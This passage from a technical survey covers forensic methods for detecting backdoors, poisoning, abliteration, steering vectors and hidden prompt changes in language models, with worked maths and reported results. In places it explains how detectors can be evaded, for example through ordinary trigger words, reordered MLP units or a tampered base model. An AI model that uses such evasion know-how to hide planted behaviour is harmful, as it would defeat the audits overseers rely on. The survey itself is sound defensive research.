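Ordinary text would hardly ever teach a model to follow one meaningless prompt with five particular random tokens, so the secret response in *Winter Soldier* is strong evidence that somebody planted it. But only someone who knows the secret can test for it. A stranger who found the response by luck could infer that it was planted deliberately, but not whether the purpose was to protect a dataset or to prepare an attack.

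### Classifications of attacks

The published schemes that come closest to covering these cases are about security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Because these dimensions are separate, one technique can appear under several goals. The capabilities include control of the training data and control of the model, which is the ability to change its weights, including by editing them directly.

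The NIST report explicitly excludes flaws that arise without an attacker. It would therefore not cover OLMo 2's faulty preference pairs, a developer's corrections or an operator's own system prompt. It discusses system prompts mainly as targets that attackers override or steal.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, is less consistent about intent. It defines data poisoning as manipulation "to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases", which implies an aim, but its examples include users who unknowingly enter private information and developers who train on unverified data. OLMo 2's faulty pairs would not count as poisoning under the definition, but they might under the examples.

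Fendley and colleagues give the most detailed description of a planted behaviour. They describe an attack by the examples the attacker selects, the trigger, the resulting behaviour and the means of delivery, and they measure it in six ways, including how well it persists through further training. They also include an "identity trigger", where the attacker adds nothing to the input and the behaviour appears on a chosen kind of text, such as text about politics. But they restrict poisoning to adversarial attacks on training, so their scheme does not cover authorised changes or system prompts.

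An investigator who has just noticed a change in a model doesn't yet know whether an attack caused it. They need a classification scheme that covers harmless explanations as well as the attacks that security teams, with good reason, concentrate on.

### Seven dimensions

The hard cases differ from one another in seven ways, and an investigator can ask about each of them separately:

- Storage place: whether the change is in the weights, the system prompt or the running state.
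- Authority: whether the people responsible for the data, the prompt and the model each agreed to it.
- Purpose: what the person who made the change wanted, such as to correct a fault, shape a product, cause harm or prove ownership.
- Disclosure: who knows about it. Anthropic described Fable 5's hidden limits in a public document but did not plan to tell the users whose answers got worse.
- Condition for activation: what has to be in the input before the behaviour appears.
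- Breadth: how much of the model's behaviour changes once the condition is met. A backdoor can have a narrow condition and a broad effect, such as turning every reply into gibberish.
- Reversibility: what it takes to undo the change.

Experiments on a model can provide evidence about where a change is stored, under what condition it takes effect and how broadly it alters behavior. Authority, purpose and disclosure are facts about people, so an investigator needs records or testimony to establish them. Whether the change can be reversed depends mostly on where it is stored and whether anyone kept an earlier version.

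The table applies the dimensions to eight cases. The backdoor and the steering vector are typical examples, and the others come from this section and earlier ones.

| Case | Storage place | Authority | Purpose | Disclosure | Condition | Breadth | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from planted web pages | weights | none | harm | secret | trigger | whatever the attacker chose | retrain, or attempt a repair |
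| Grok's set political line, May 2025 | system prompt | none, according to xAI | push a political line | xAI confirmed it a day later | none apparent | replies on unrelated topics | delete the line |
| Codex's line about goblins | system prompt | developer | correct a habit | public after a press report | none | mentions of certain creatures | delete the line |
| K2 Team's training against loops | weights | developer | correct a fault | technical report | none | repetitive output | return to earlier weights |
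| Distilled medical prompt | weights | developer | improve answers | published study | medical question | one kind of task | return to earlier weights |
| *Winter Soldier* secret | weights | over the data, not the model | prove use of a dataset | hidden from the model's developer | secret prompt | one short response | retrain without the planted texts |
| Operator's whale vector | running state | operator | shape a product | users not told | none | potentially every reply | stop adding the vector |
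| Abliterated download | weights | not from the original developer | stop refusals | sometimes in the model's name | request the original would refuse | many kinds of refusal | download the original |

The web backdoor and the *Winter Soldier* secret are stored in the same place and triggered by similar conditions, so a detector that looks for hidden triggers may flag both. They differ mainly in authority and purpose, which matter most in deciding whether to call a lawyer or a security team. The lines in Grok's and Codex's prompts also differ in authority and purpose, but an operator can remove both the same way.

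### Where each kind can leave a trace

Where a change is stored determines where it can leave traces. A steering vector, for example, cannot alter activations in layers computed before it is added. Investigators can use this to rule out causes. If a model's behaviour changes but the checksum of its weight file does not, neither poisoning nor fine-tuning caused the change.

In the table, "possible" means the change can leave a measurable difference from a reference model, not that a detector will find it. "None" means the method cannot leave one. The entries apply when someone has made only one kind of change and the investigator gives both models the same conversation.

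| Kind of change | Weights | System prompt | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | possible | none | possible, perhaps only with the trigger | possible, perhaps only with the trigger |
| Prompt steering | none | the new or altered text | possible while that text, or a reply written under it, is in the input; otherwise none | possible under the same condition; otherwise none |
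| Corrective fine-tuning | possible | none | possible | possible, including on unrelated requests |
| Activation steering | none | none | possible after the operator adds the vector; none in earlier layers | possible while the operator adds the vector; otherwise none |
| Direct weight edit | possible in the edited matrices; none in the others | none | possible from the first edited layer onwards; none before it | possible |

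## Traces in the weights

If an operator changes only the system prompt, the difference between the old and new weights is exactly zero. Matching cryptographic hashes of the two weight files show this without any subtraction, because these hashes are designed so that two different files will practically never share one.

A different hash is much less informative than a matching one, because the hash changes completely if one weight out of nine billion changes or if someone saves the same model in another file format.

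Even a matching hash covers only the files someone checked, while a running model also needs code and may have extra parts. Microsoft therefore calls for protecting the integrity of models from development through deployment. The summary of a talk at an OWASP (2026) conference describes a working backdoor that the speakers made by adding 136 kilobytes of new weights to a security model from Cisco. They report that the backdoor passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison, presumably because the original weights are still in place. They also point out that a publisher's digital signature proves where a model came from, but not what its weights contain.

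### From two sets of weights to a few directions

If someone did train the model, an investigator has to work out what the difference means, and nobody can read a list of nine billion small numbers. Zhong and Raghunathan reduce it to a few dozen directions per layer. Take one matrix *W*, which turns a list of activations *a* into an output *Wa*. Fine-tuning changes that output by

W_new a − W_old a = (W_new − W_old) a = ΔW a

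so the difference ΔW determines everything the matrix now does differently with a given input. The singular value decomposition, which Jain and colleagues applied to safety fine-tuning, splits ΔW into parts, each with an input pattern *v*, an output direction *u* and a singular value σ. To find the first part, look for the input of length 1 that gives the longest output. That input is *v*₁, the length of the output is the singular value σ₁, and the direction of the output is *u*₁. The next part comes from the same search among inputs at right angles to *v*₁, and so on.

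Suppose the difference is a matrix with two rows, (0, 0) and (1.8, 2.4). Two inputs of length 1 show how it works:

(0.6, 0.8) → (0, 1.8 × 0.6 + 2.4 × 0.8) = (0, 3)

(0.8, −0.6) → (0, 1.8 × 0.8 − 2.4 × 0.6) = (0, 0)

The matrix responds most strongly to inputs in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and not at all to (0.8, −0.6). Its only non-zero singular value is 3, with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *u* = (0, 1). An input that partly resembles *v*, such as (1, 0), gives (0, 1.8). Whatever the input, fine-tuning can change the output only in the direction *u*, which here means only its second number.

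The way training works suggests that the largest parts are meaningful. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that training changes a matrix by adding small corrections, one for each token in the training data. Each correction combines the input at that token with an error signal. For example, 500 corrections of size 0.01 add up to 5 if they all point the same way, but only to about 0.22 if they point in random directions, because they mostly cancel. A habit that appears consistently in the training data should therefore produce a large singular value.

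Zhong and Raghunathan apply this to two matrices in each layer, the last in the attention step and the last in the MLP. Only these matrices add directly to a token's list of activations, so Petrowitsch and colleagues call them writers. They call the others readers, because those take the list as their input. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 largest parts from each writer, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

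### Turning a direction into words

In a model of ordinary size, a direction is a list of several thousand numbers. The logit lens turns it into words by treating it as if it were the final version of a token's list, from which the model computes its logits:

scores = W_U norm(u)

Here *W_U* is the matrix that produces the logits, and "norm" is the rescaling the model applies just before it. If "whale" and "ocean" get the highest scores, the layer has probably learned to write something that makes the model talk about whales. Since *u* and *v* can both change sign without changing their product, an investigator has to decode −*u* as well.

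The logit lens assumes that later layers don't change the direction, which is often wrong. In a model with only two activations per token, suppose the first raises the logit of "whale" at the output and the second raises that of "recipe". The logit lens then decodes the direction (0, 1) from the example as "recipe". But if the later layers swap the two numbers, the direction reaches the output as (1, 0) and actually promotes "whale".

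The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, corrects for this with a matrix *J* for each layer:

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

scores = W_U norm(J u)

Each entry of *J* measures how much one number in the final list changes when one number at the earlier layer changes slightly. In the toy model, *J* has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the lens correctly returns "whale". A real model's response depends on the text it is processing, so *J* has to be averaged over many texts. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 passages of ordinary text, each at most 128 tokens long. They need to compute *J* only once for each base model, however many suspect models they compare with it.

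An average over very different contexts can be noisy. A refinement called the J++-lens sorts activations into eight clusters, computes a matrix for each, and combines the matrices in proportions chosen to give sensible readings on unrelated test questions.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried all three lenses on a model with four billion weights that brings up whales after a trigger string. They ranked 72,558 words by how prominently they appeared across the layers. The highest-ranked whale word was 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the Jacobian lens and first with the J++-lens. Within a typical layer the Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens, but it also promoted the same unrelated words in layer after layer, so these ranked above the whale words in the combined list. The ranks understate the difficulty for an investigator who doesn't know what to look for, because the logit lens list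 started with uninformative entries such as "for", "s" and "t", and even the J++-lens list continued with "the" and "for" after "whale".

The readers can help to find the trigger. A reader's *v* vectors are patterns in a token's activations that the fine-tuned matrix has learned to respond to. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranked the tokens by how well they matched these patterns. The trigger came first or second, except in models where the hidden behaviour dominated the training data, and there the words of the behaviour came first. However, the trigger ranked just as high in control models, which had trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A high rank therefore shows that the token was prominent in the training data, but the investigator still has to test whether it triggers any hidden behaviour.

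### Backdoors, erased topics and commercial models

Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to monitor a model while people use it, rather than decoding them into tokens. For each direction, their program records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations in normal conversations, and it flags any input whose similarity falls outside this range. It then widens the range to include the new value, so an operator who ignores the first alarm may not get another for the same trigger.

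The number of false alarms falls as the program sees more traffic. If normal conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the *n*th one sets a new high for a given direction is 1/*n*, and the chance of a new low is the same. With *t* directions, the false alarm rate is at most about

2t / n

For 1,280 directions and a million conversations, this is 0.26 per cent.

The researchers tested the monitor on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests, and on models that others had fine-tuned to forget something. The table gives the percentage of relevant conversations the monitor had flagged by the end of the model's answer, and the percentage of normal conversations it flagged by mistake.

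| What the fine-tuning did | Flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100 | 0.20 to 0.42 |
| Backdoor by LoRA, several triggers in one model | 66.67 | 0.24 |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93.33 to 100 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| Backdoor by reinforcement learning on poisoned preferences | 99.81 | 0.70 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 91.00 | 1.79 |
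| Forgetting hazardous biology and hacking (Zephyr-RMU) | 36.21 | 0.74 |
| Disrupting harmful content (Circuit Breaker) | 95.42 | 0.90 |

The paper's text gives 93 to 100 per cent for backdoors, which leaves out the weak result for several triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both appeared often in the normal conversations, so the normal range already included the model's reaction to them. The monitor did much better with other words. An attacker who chooses an ordinary trigger would therefore have an advantage against this monitor, as with the file path in Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents.

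To make the model appear to forget a topic, fine-tuning had to teach it to behave differently when the topic comes up, and the monitor detects that new behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan showed that the directions also help to cause this behaviour. When they steered Zephyr-RMU's activations along these directions, the model regained 76.92 per cent of its original performance on the hazardous biology questions and 38.61 per cent on those about hacking. The high detection rates depend on a favourable set-up, because the researchers removed the forgotten topics from the conversations that defined the normal range, which an investigator who doesn't know the topics can't do.

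An investigator without a hypothesis can instead read the conversations that score highest and lowest on each direction. For the model trained to forget Harry Potter, many of these were about Harry Potter. Zhong and Raghunathan then ran a million conversations through three widely used models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 describe what the ten highest and ten lowest conversations for each direction had in common. The word "emoji" appeared in the descriptions of 26 directions for Qwen, one for OLMo and two for Llama. Six of Qwen's directions concerned politics, mostly Chinese political essays, while the other models had none. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, which surprised the researchers.

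Some of these findings matched the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in half of its answers. But OLMo did so in 26 per cent and Llama in only 6 per cent, although Llama had more emoji directions. The number of directions is therefore a poor measure of how strong a habit is.

OLMo's training data are public, so the directions could be compared with the data. Midjourney prompts made up only 0.10 to 0.13 per cent of the sampled examples but accounted for three directions, while political content made up 1.74 to 3.74 per cent and accounted for none. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a topic may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. Whatever the reason, an investigator can't conclude from a missing direction that the training data contained nothing on a topic.

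### Corrections and sabotage leave the same kind of trace

The same method found both the sabotage in the upper half of the table and the attempts in the lower half to make models safer or remove copyrighted knowledge. It detects changes, which may or may not be malicious. Among the commercial models, about 5.5 per cent of the directions in both Llama and Qwen had "refusal" in their descriptions. One would expect this after ordinary safety fine-tuning, but a jailbreaking backdoor also alters refusal behaviour.

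Petrowitsch and colleagues ran into this problem with a backdoor that switches off refusals. When they had trained it with LoRA, their weight-based readings put words such as "illegal" and "harmful" near the top, which looked like a detection. But the control model, which had learned to refuse with or without the trigger, ranked those words just as high. With full fine-tuning the backdoored model ranked them higher than its control, though only by a little. The readings correctly showed that training had affected refusals, and somebody who took them as proof of a backdoor would have accused the control model too. (A later section compares weight-based methods with those that read activations and outputs.)

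### Microsoft's guidance on edited weights

Some direct edits leave a more distinctive pattern in the weights than training does. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (10 November 2026) presents Lazarus, a demonstration of a backdoor made by editing a few neurons. According to Help Net Security's report on the accompanying guidance, ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes widely over the weights, whereas implanting neurons usually makes large changes to just a few weight vectors, such as single rows of a matrix.

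A measure of the total change can miss this. Suppose fine-tuning moves each of a matrix's 4,096 rows by a distance of 1. The total size of the change, the square root of the sum of squares, is

√(4,096 × 1²) = 64

An edit that moves only one row, by 64, can have the same total size as an edit that moves many rows by at most 1 each. An investigator has to compare the rows one by one to tell the two apart.

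Looking for a few strongly changed rows would not catch every direct edit. Abliteration removes the refusal direction *r* from a matrix, so the difference is

ΔW = −r(rᵀW)

Removing the refusal direction from a weight matrix can alter every row slightly, much as fine-tuning does. But the change has only one non-zero singular value, and its left singular vector, *u*, is the refusal direction up to sign. If the changes to dozens of matrices each have this same *u* alone, somebody almost certainly calculated them. A backdoor trained into the model through poisoned data need not show either pattern.

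Microsoft also recommends having advanced AI agents audit weights, because its researchers found that such agents can spot anomalous edits when asked to look for them. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the company gave no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch an attacker who tries to evade them. Microsoft itself wants third-party models to carry a statement that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behaviour. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of its researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original, unmodified weights.

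### When the comparison fails

An investigator often has no original model for comparison because the developer never released it. Zhong and Raghunathan tried applying singular value decomposition directly to the suspect model's weights, without first subtracting the original's. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. The poor results may occur because the largest components of the full weight matrices reflect what the model learned in pretraining, while the later change appears only in much smaller components.

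A false claim about a model's origin causes a similar problem. If the uploader names the wrong base model, the investigator computes

W_suspect − W_named = (W_suspect − W_true) + (W_true − W_named)

The first bracket is the change that matters, and the second is the difference between two base models, which may be many times larger. Subtracting several candidate bases can help, because the true one should usually leave the smallest difference. It won't help if the uploader tampered with a base model, fine-tuned it, and published the tampered version as the original, because the tampering is then in both models and cancels out. A hash or signature from the base model's actual developer would expose the substitution. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) ("Microsoft has learned to hide a backdoor in 10 neurons"), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Microsoft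 is working on such signatures, along with checks of origin and automatic weight analysis, for its Foundry platform.

Even with the right base model, the result depends on how the fine-tuning was done. A LoRA correction of rank 8 has at most eight non-zero singular values in each matrix, so the 20 directions that Zhong and Raghunathan keep cover all of it. Full fine-tuning can spread a change over thousands of directions. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor worked well on backdoors from full fine-tuning, but those models had learned little else. In a large instruction-tuning run, the model learns many other things too, so a planted behaviour may fall outside the top 20, as OLMo's political data did.

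Different weights can also produce identical behaviour. Reordering the units inside an MLP, along with the matching rows and columns, leaves the model's answers unchanged. But Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this makes the difference from the base model large in every direction, which can hide a backdoor. The method can also miss a fine-tune that changes only the readers, because the writers are then the same as in the base model.

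## Traces in the activations

An investigator who compares activations instead of weights can ignore a reordering of the units inside an MLP, because the reordering does not change the layer's output. The comparison also shows how altered weights affect the model's processing of a given text. However, the result depends on which text the investigator chooses, and that text may not contain a backdoor's trigger.

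### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe a simple comparison of this kind in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 passages of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they compute an average difference for each of the first five tokens:

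δ_j = average over x of [ h_tuned(x)_j − h_base(x)_j ]

Here *x* is a passage, *j* is a token's position in it and *h* is the list of activations at that token. Suppose the list has only two numbers. Fine-tuning changes them from (1, 4) to (3, 5) on an article about railways, and from (5, 2) to (7, 1) on one about taxes. The differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), which average (2, 0). The average keeps the 2 that fine-tuning adds to the first number whatever the text, while the changes to the second number depend on the text and cancel out.

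The logit lens can turn δ into words, but Patchscope worked better. The researchers write a prompt that repeats each word after an arrow and ends in a question mark. They replace the question mark's activations with a scaled copy of δ and let the model continue. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to produce tokens that match the inserted activations. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, these tokens included "culinary". At the most informative position, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model.

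Patchscope uses a model with no special training for the task, whereas an activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An investigator could give it δ and ask what the fine-tuning was about. The answer is easier to use than a list of tokens, but an oracle can make things up like any other language model, so the investigator still has to check it against the suspect model's behaviour.

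Minder and colleagues also use δ as a steering vector, adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token to exaggerate what the model learned in fine-tuning. One of their models had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers, much as Clarke and colleagues' model learned to answer in German. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

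To find out whether such clues identify the aim of the training, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and had another model grade its guesses from 1 to 5. They used 33 test models, built on seven models with between 1 and 32 billion weights:

- 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents;
- six had become broadly misaligned through training on bad medical, financial or sports advice;
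- six played a game in which they hid a word and gave hints;
- one preferred cats.

A competing black-box agent received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts but no clues from the activations. Some agents could also send extra prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model.

| Agent | Extra prompts | Grade of 2 or more (% of models) | Grade of 4 or more (% of models) |
|---|---|---|---|
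| With activation differences | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Black-box | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The first column of grades is less impressive than it looks, because a guess could earn a 2 by naming only the general subject. For the baking model, "cakes" was enough for a 2, but higher grades required particular false facts, such as the wrong oven temperature. The agent could therefore usually identify the subject from the clues, but less often what the model had learned about it. Black-box agents did very well on the word game because those models' replies openly revealed the game.

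The method also worked with an older reference model. For five false facts in each of two models, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned assistant with the base model from before any assistant training. The agent's grades did not differ significantly from those obtained with the usual reference model, even though the differences between the compared models now included the effects of assistant training. This would help an investigator who has the base model but not the version from just before the suspected change.

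### Why the trace is so clear

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time. Fine-tuning doesn't penalize this, since no example is about anything else.

They tested this on three small models by replacing one component of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's:

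h′ = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned

*P* keeps only the part of a list that lies along δ, and *I* − *P* keeps the rest. In the two-number example, where δ points along the first number, (3, 5) would become (1, 5). This replacement made all three models' predictions worse on the fine-tuning data, so the constant signal had been useful there. On ordinary web text, it improved two models' predictions, as one would expect if those models had overfitted. Gemma 3 1B's predictions got slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions worsened them about as much.

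This explanation suggests that the method works best on narrow fine-tuning. Training on varied conversations, such as those used to turn a base model into an assistant, left little or no readable trace, and adapting a model to a broader subject area left a weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning did. Mixing unrelated text into the training data also weakened the trace, so results depend partly on how researchers build their test models. A developer's corrective fine-tuning often covers many subjects, so it may not show up. None of the 33 models had a backdoor, so the 91 per cent figure doesn't measure how well the method detects behaviour that waits for a trigger.

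### A hidden prompt and a difference of zero

If an operator has steered a model only through its system prompt, the original and the suspect have the same weights *W*. An investigator who runs both without the prompt is doing the same calculation twice:

δ_j = h(W, x)_j − h(W, x)_j = 0

Different hardware may add tiny rounding errors, but there is no trace of the prompt to decode, and steering with a list of zeros does nothing. The operator may still put a prompt in front of users' messages, so the investigator can't conclude from this that users are getting the original model's behaviour.

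If the prompt *s* is present when the suspect model runs, the formula becomes

δ_j = h(W, s + x)_j − h(W, x)_j

Attention now carries information from the prompt into the tokens of the passage, so the difference will generally not be zero. With the line about whales in the prompt, the difference might decode to words about the sea, though Minder and colleagues did not test this. Part of the difference would come from having extra text before the passage, so a fairer comparison would give the original model a neutral prompt of the same length. If both models get the same prompt, the difference is again zero unless their weights differ.

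An auditor needs access to the operator's running system to record activations with the prompt in place, and anyone with that much access could probably read the prompt itself. The recording would be more useful for detecting a steering vector, which the prompt would not reveal. At the layer where the operator adds the vector α*v*, the steered and unsteered activations for the same input differ by exactly α*v*.

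### Prompted and trained versions of one behaviour

Once the prompt is present, both prompting and training leave traces in the activations, and these have features in common. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) measured how far a different prompt moves a model's activations, relative to their original size:

‖X_B − X_A‖² / ‖X_A‖²

*X_A* and *X_B* are the activations under the two prompts. In three models with up to about eight billion weights, the change grew from the early layers to the late ones. The effect of fine-tuning can also grow with depth. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compared six specialised versions of each base model, made either by prompting or by fine-tuning. The activations of the fine-tuned versions were 1.4 to 6.8 times as far apart as those of the prompted versions, and the ratio increased with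 depth. The size of the change is therefore a clue to whether a model was prompted or fine-tuned, but at a ratio of 1.4 a forceful prompt could easily be mistaken for light training.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) make a more direct comparison in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They tested whether a model that asserts an outdated belief in character also represents it internally as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and repeated the main tests on a smaller Qwen model. Darwin, for example, would have accepted the false claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

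They measured this with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to separate 800 true statements from 800 false ones by their activations. They scaled its score so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. If the model came to represent a trained-in false belief as fully true, the belief's score would rise from about 0 to about 1.

With a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. After LoRA fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, it did so 98.4 per cent of the time, and its opinions became more typical of the character. Neither method changed the truth scores much. Two other kinds of training changed them more. Character training distils a written description of the character into the model and then trains it on the character's accounts of itself. The other method involved no historical character and trained the model on narrow bad advice until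 it became broadly misaligned. The table gives the results for Llama, including how often the model stood by a claim when challenged.

| Training | Rise in truth score of relevant false claims | Claims defended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2 |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3 |
| Bad advice | 0.28 | 56 |

The 0.28 is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, so it isn't directly comparable with Darwin's physics. The models did not come to represent even these claims as fully true.

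Prompting and light fine-tuning also had similar effects on the scores. Both raised the scores of false claims the character would have believed, relative to other false claims from the same period, by 0.86 with the prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning. An investigator who saw only these scores could hardly tell which method had produced them.

However, Sturgeon and colleagues kept the character's system prompt when testing the fine-tuned models, so much of the 0.93 may come from the prompt. Testing the same models without the prompt would show what the training had stored in the weights. The experiment shows that a trained persona can be about as shallow as a prompted one, but it doesn't show how to tell the two apart.

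Models that describe themselves similarly can also behave differently. *Personascope*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort in much the same way whether the persona came from a prompt, examples or fine-tuning, but its answers to questions about what to do differed substantially depending on the method.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) computed directions for hundreds of character types and found that the main one measures a model's distance from its usual assistant persona. An investigator could use this measure to notice that a model is out of character, but would still have to remove the prompt to find out whether it caused the shift.

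### Four signs of altered safety training

Some detectors look for the loss of a structure that safety training normally creates. Messenger (2026), who works at Google Cloud, describes one called AMS in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*. It gives a model 16 pairs of requests that resemble each other in wording but not in harm, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. It then finds the direction between the average activations of the two groups and measures how far each request lies along it. The separation is

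separation = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / σ_pooled

where each μ is a group's average position along the direction and σ_pooled, the pooled standard deviation, summarises the spread within the groups. If the averages are 9 and 1 and the pooled standard deviation is 2, the separation is 4. The tool tries several layers and uses the one with the largest value. It also repeats the procedure for two related concepts, resistance to injected instructions and the ability to refuse.

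A separation above 3.5 is a pass, one below 2 is critical, and anything in between is a warning. None of this requires a reference model. If one is available, a second check requires the cosine similarity between the two models' directions to be above 0.8 and their separations to differ by less than 20 per cent.

Messenger scanned 14 models with 1 to 9 billion weights and describes four signatures. He also sent each model 20 harmful requests. "Compliance" in the table is the percentage of these that the model went along with.

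| Signature | Examples | Separation | Similarity to the original direction | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent or removed | two base Llama models, two Dolphin models | 0.48 to 1.38 | 0.38 for one Dolphin model | 75 to 95 |
| Groups closer together, direction rotated | an abliterated Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33, down from 5.67 | 0.45 on average, 0.30 at lowest | 93 |
| Direction rotated, groups still apart | an abliterated Gemma 2 9B | 4.54, down from 4.66 | 0.84 on average, 0.70 at lowest | 100 |
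| Neither changed | DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45, down from 5.67 | reported as preserved | 97 |

The two abliterated models differ because their makers used different methods. The maker of the Gemma version reported that the usual weight edit did not work as expected because Gemma rescales activations before adding them to a token's list. The maker therefore used another kind of intervention.

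DarkIdol is the case that AMS cannot detect. Its separation stayed above 4 at every layer Messenger tried, from a fifth to nine-tenths of the way through the model, so choosing a different layer would not have helped. The model evidently still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but answers both. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. Messenger suggests that the fine-tuning may have changed mainly the last layers or the choice of output tokens, but did not verify this.

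The evidence that the second check detects the abliterated Gemma is weaker than Messenger claims. At the layer AMS would normally use, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15 per cent, both within the tool's own limits. The similarity falls below 0.8 at some other layers, so an investigator would have to compare several layers and would need a new rule for how many may fail.

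To estimate accuracy, Messenger recalculated the thresholds from 13 models at a time and used them to classify the one left out. This put 10 of the 14 models (71 per cent) in the expected category. Calling every model a pass would have been correct for 7. A standard 95 per cent interval for the accuracy is about 45 to 88 per cent, and even that assumes 14 independent models, whereas nine of these are Llama models or derived from one. Some of the errors are also debatable. Mistral 7B Instruct counted as an error because it is labelled as having had ordinary instruction tuning, but it complied with 95 per cent of the harmful requests, so its low score of 1.39 was arguably a useful warning.

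Across the 14 models, those with a larger separation tended to comply less (correlation −0.546, 95 per cent interval roughly −0.83 to −0.02). Separation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in compliance. A correlation based only on the models' ranks was not statistically significant. The measure of compliance was also rough, because a program judged it by looking for refusal phrases in the first 250 characters of each answer.

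Individual scores are uncertain too. Messenger drew 16 pairs from the original ones 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the separations. In 62 per cent of cases, the 95 per cent interval included the pass mark of 3.5. He recommends using the lower end of the interval, but four of the six instruction-tuned models that passed would then fail.

The fourteen models show that each signature exists, but not how common it is or how often AMS would detect it. The abliterated Gemma and DarkIdol are each the only example of their signature, while Messenger cites a count of 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models on Hugging Face. In practice, the most useful result is a very low separation, which always went with high compliance in this sample. A pass does not show that a model is safe, and Messenger recommends testing the behaviour of every model that passes. AMS also does not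 check for changes made through a prompt. When Messenger compared a model with itself, the similarity was exactly 1.

### Filtering the difference with a sparse autoencoder

A detector that measures only the size of the difference between two models' activations will react to any fine-tuning, including a harmless change of tone. Parekh (2026) tries to separate the two in *CANARY*, a method for finding out whether someone has mixed harmful examples into a fine-tuning set. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection and then rebuild the list from them. The patterns are called features:

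h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature's pattern and each *f* is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token. Researchers hope that each feature, unlike most single activations, corresponds to something recognisable, such as drug doses or bulleted lists.

CANARY trains the autoencoder on the original model. It then runs the original and the suspect model on 10 to 30 prompts from the subject of the fine-tuning, takes the difference Δ*h* at the last token, breaks it into features and removes those that Parekh identifies with style and formatting. The score is the squared length of what remains:

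S(x) = ‖ Dec( mask( Enc(Δh) ) ) ‖²

"Enc" finds the features, "mask" sets the unwanted ones to zero and "Dec" rebuilds the list. Suppose that Δ*h* consists of a feature for dangerous doses with strength 3 and one for a chatty tone with strength 4, whose patterns have length 1 and are at right angles. Removing the tone feature reduces the squared length from 3² + 4² = 25 to 3² = 9. The score is calculated for each prompt and then averaged, so differences that point in opposite directions on different prompts don't cancel, as they do in the Activation Difference Lens.

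In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion weights on medical advice, of which between 1 and 20 per cent was harmful. He measured detection by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. CANARY reached 1.000 at every level of contamination. A method that exaggerates the difference between the two models' outputs and looks for harmful text found nothing below 7.5 per cent contamination. When Parekh trained the model on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens instead, CANARY's AUROC was about 0.5, as it should be for a detector of harm.

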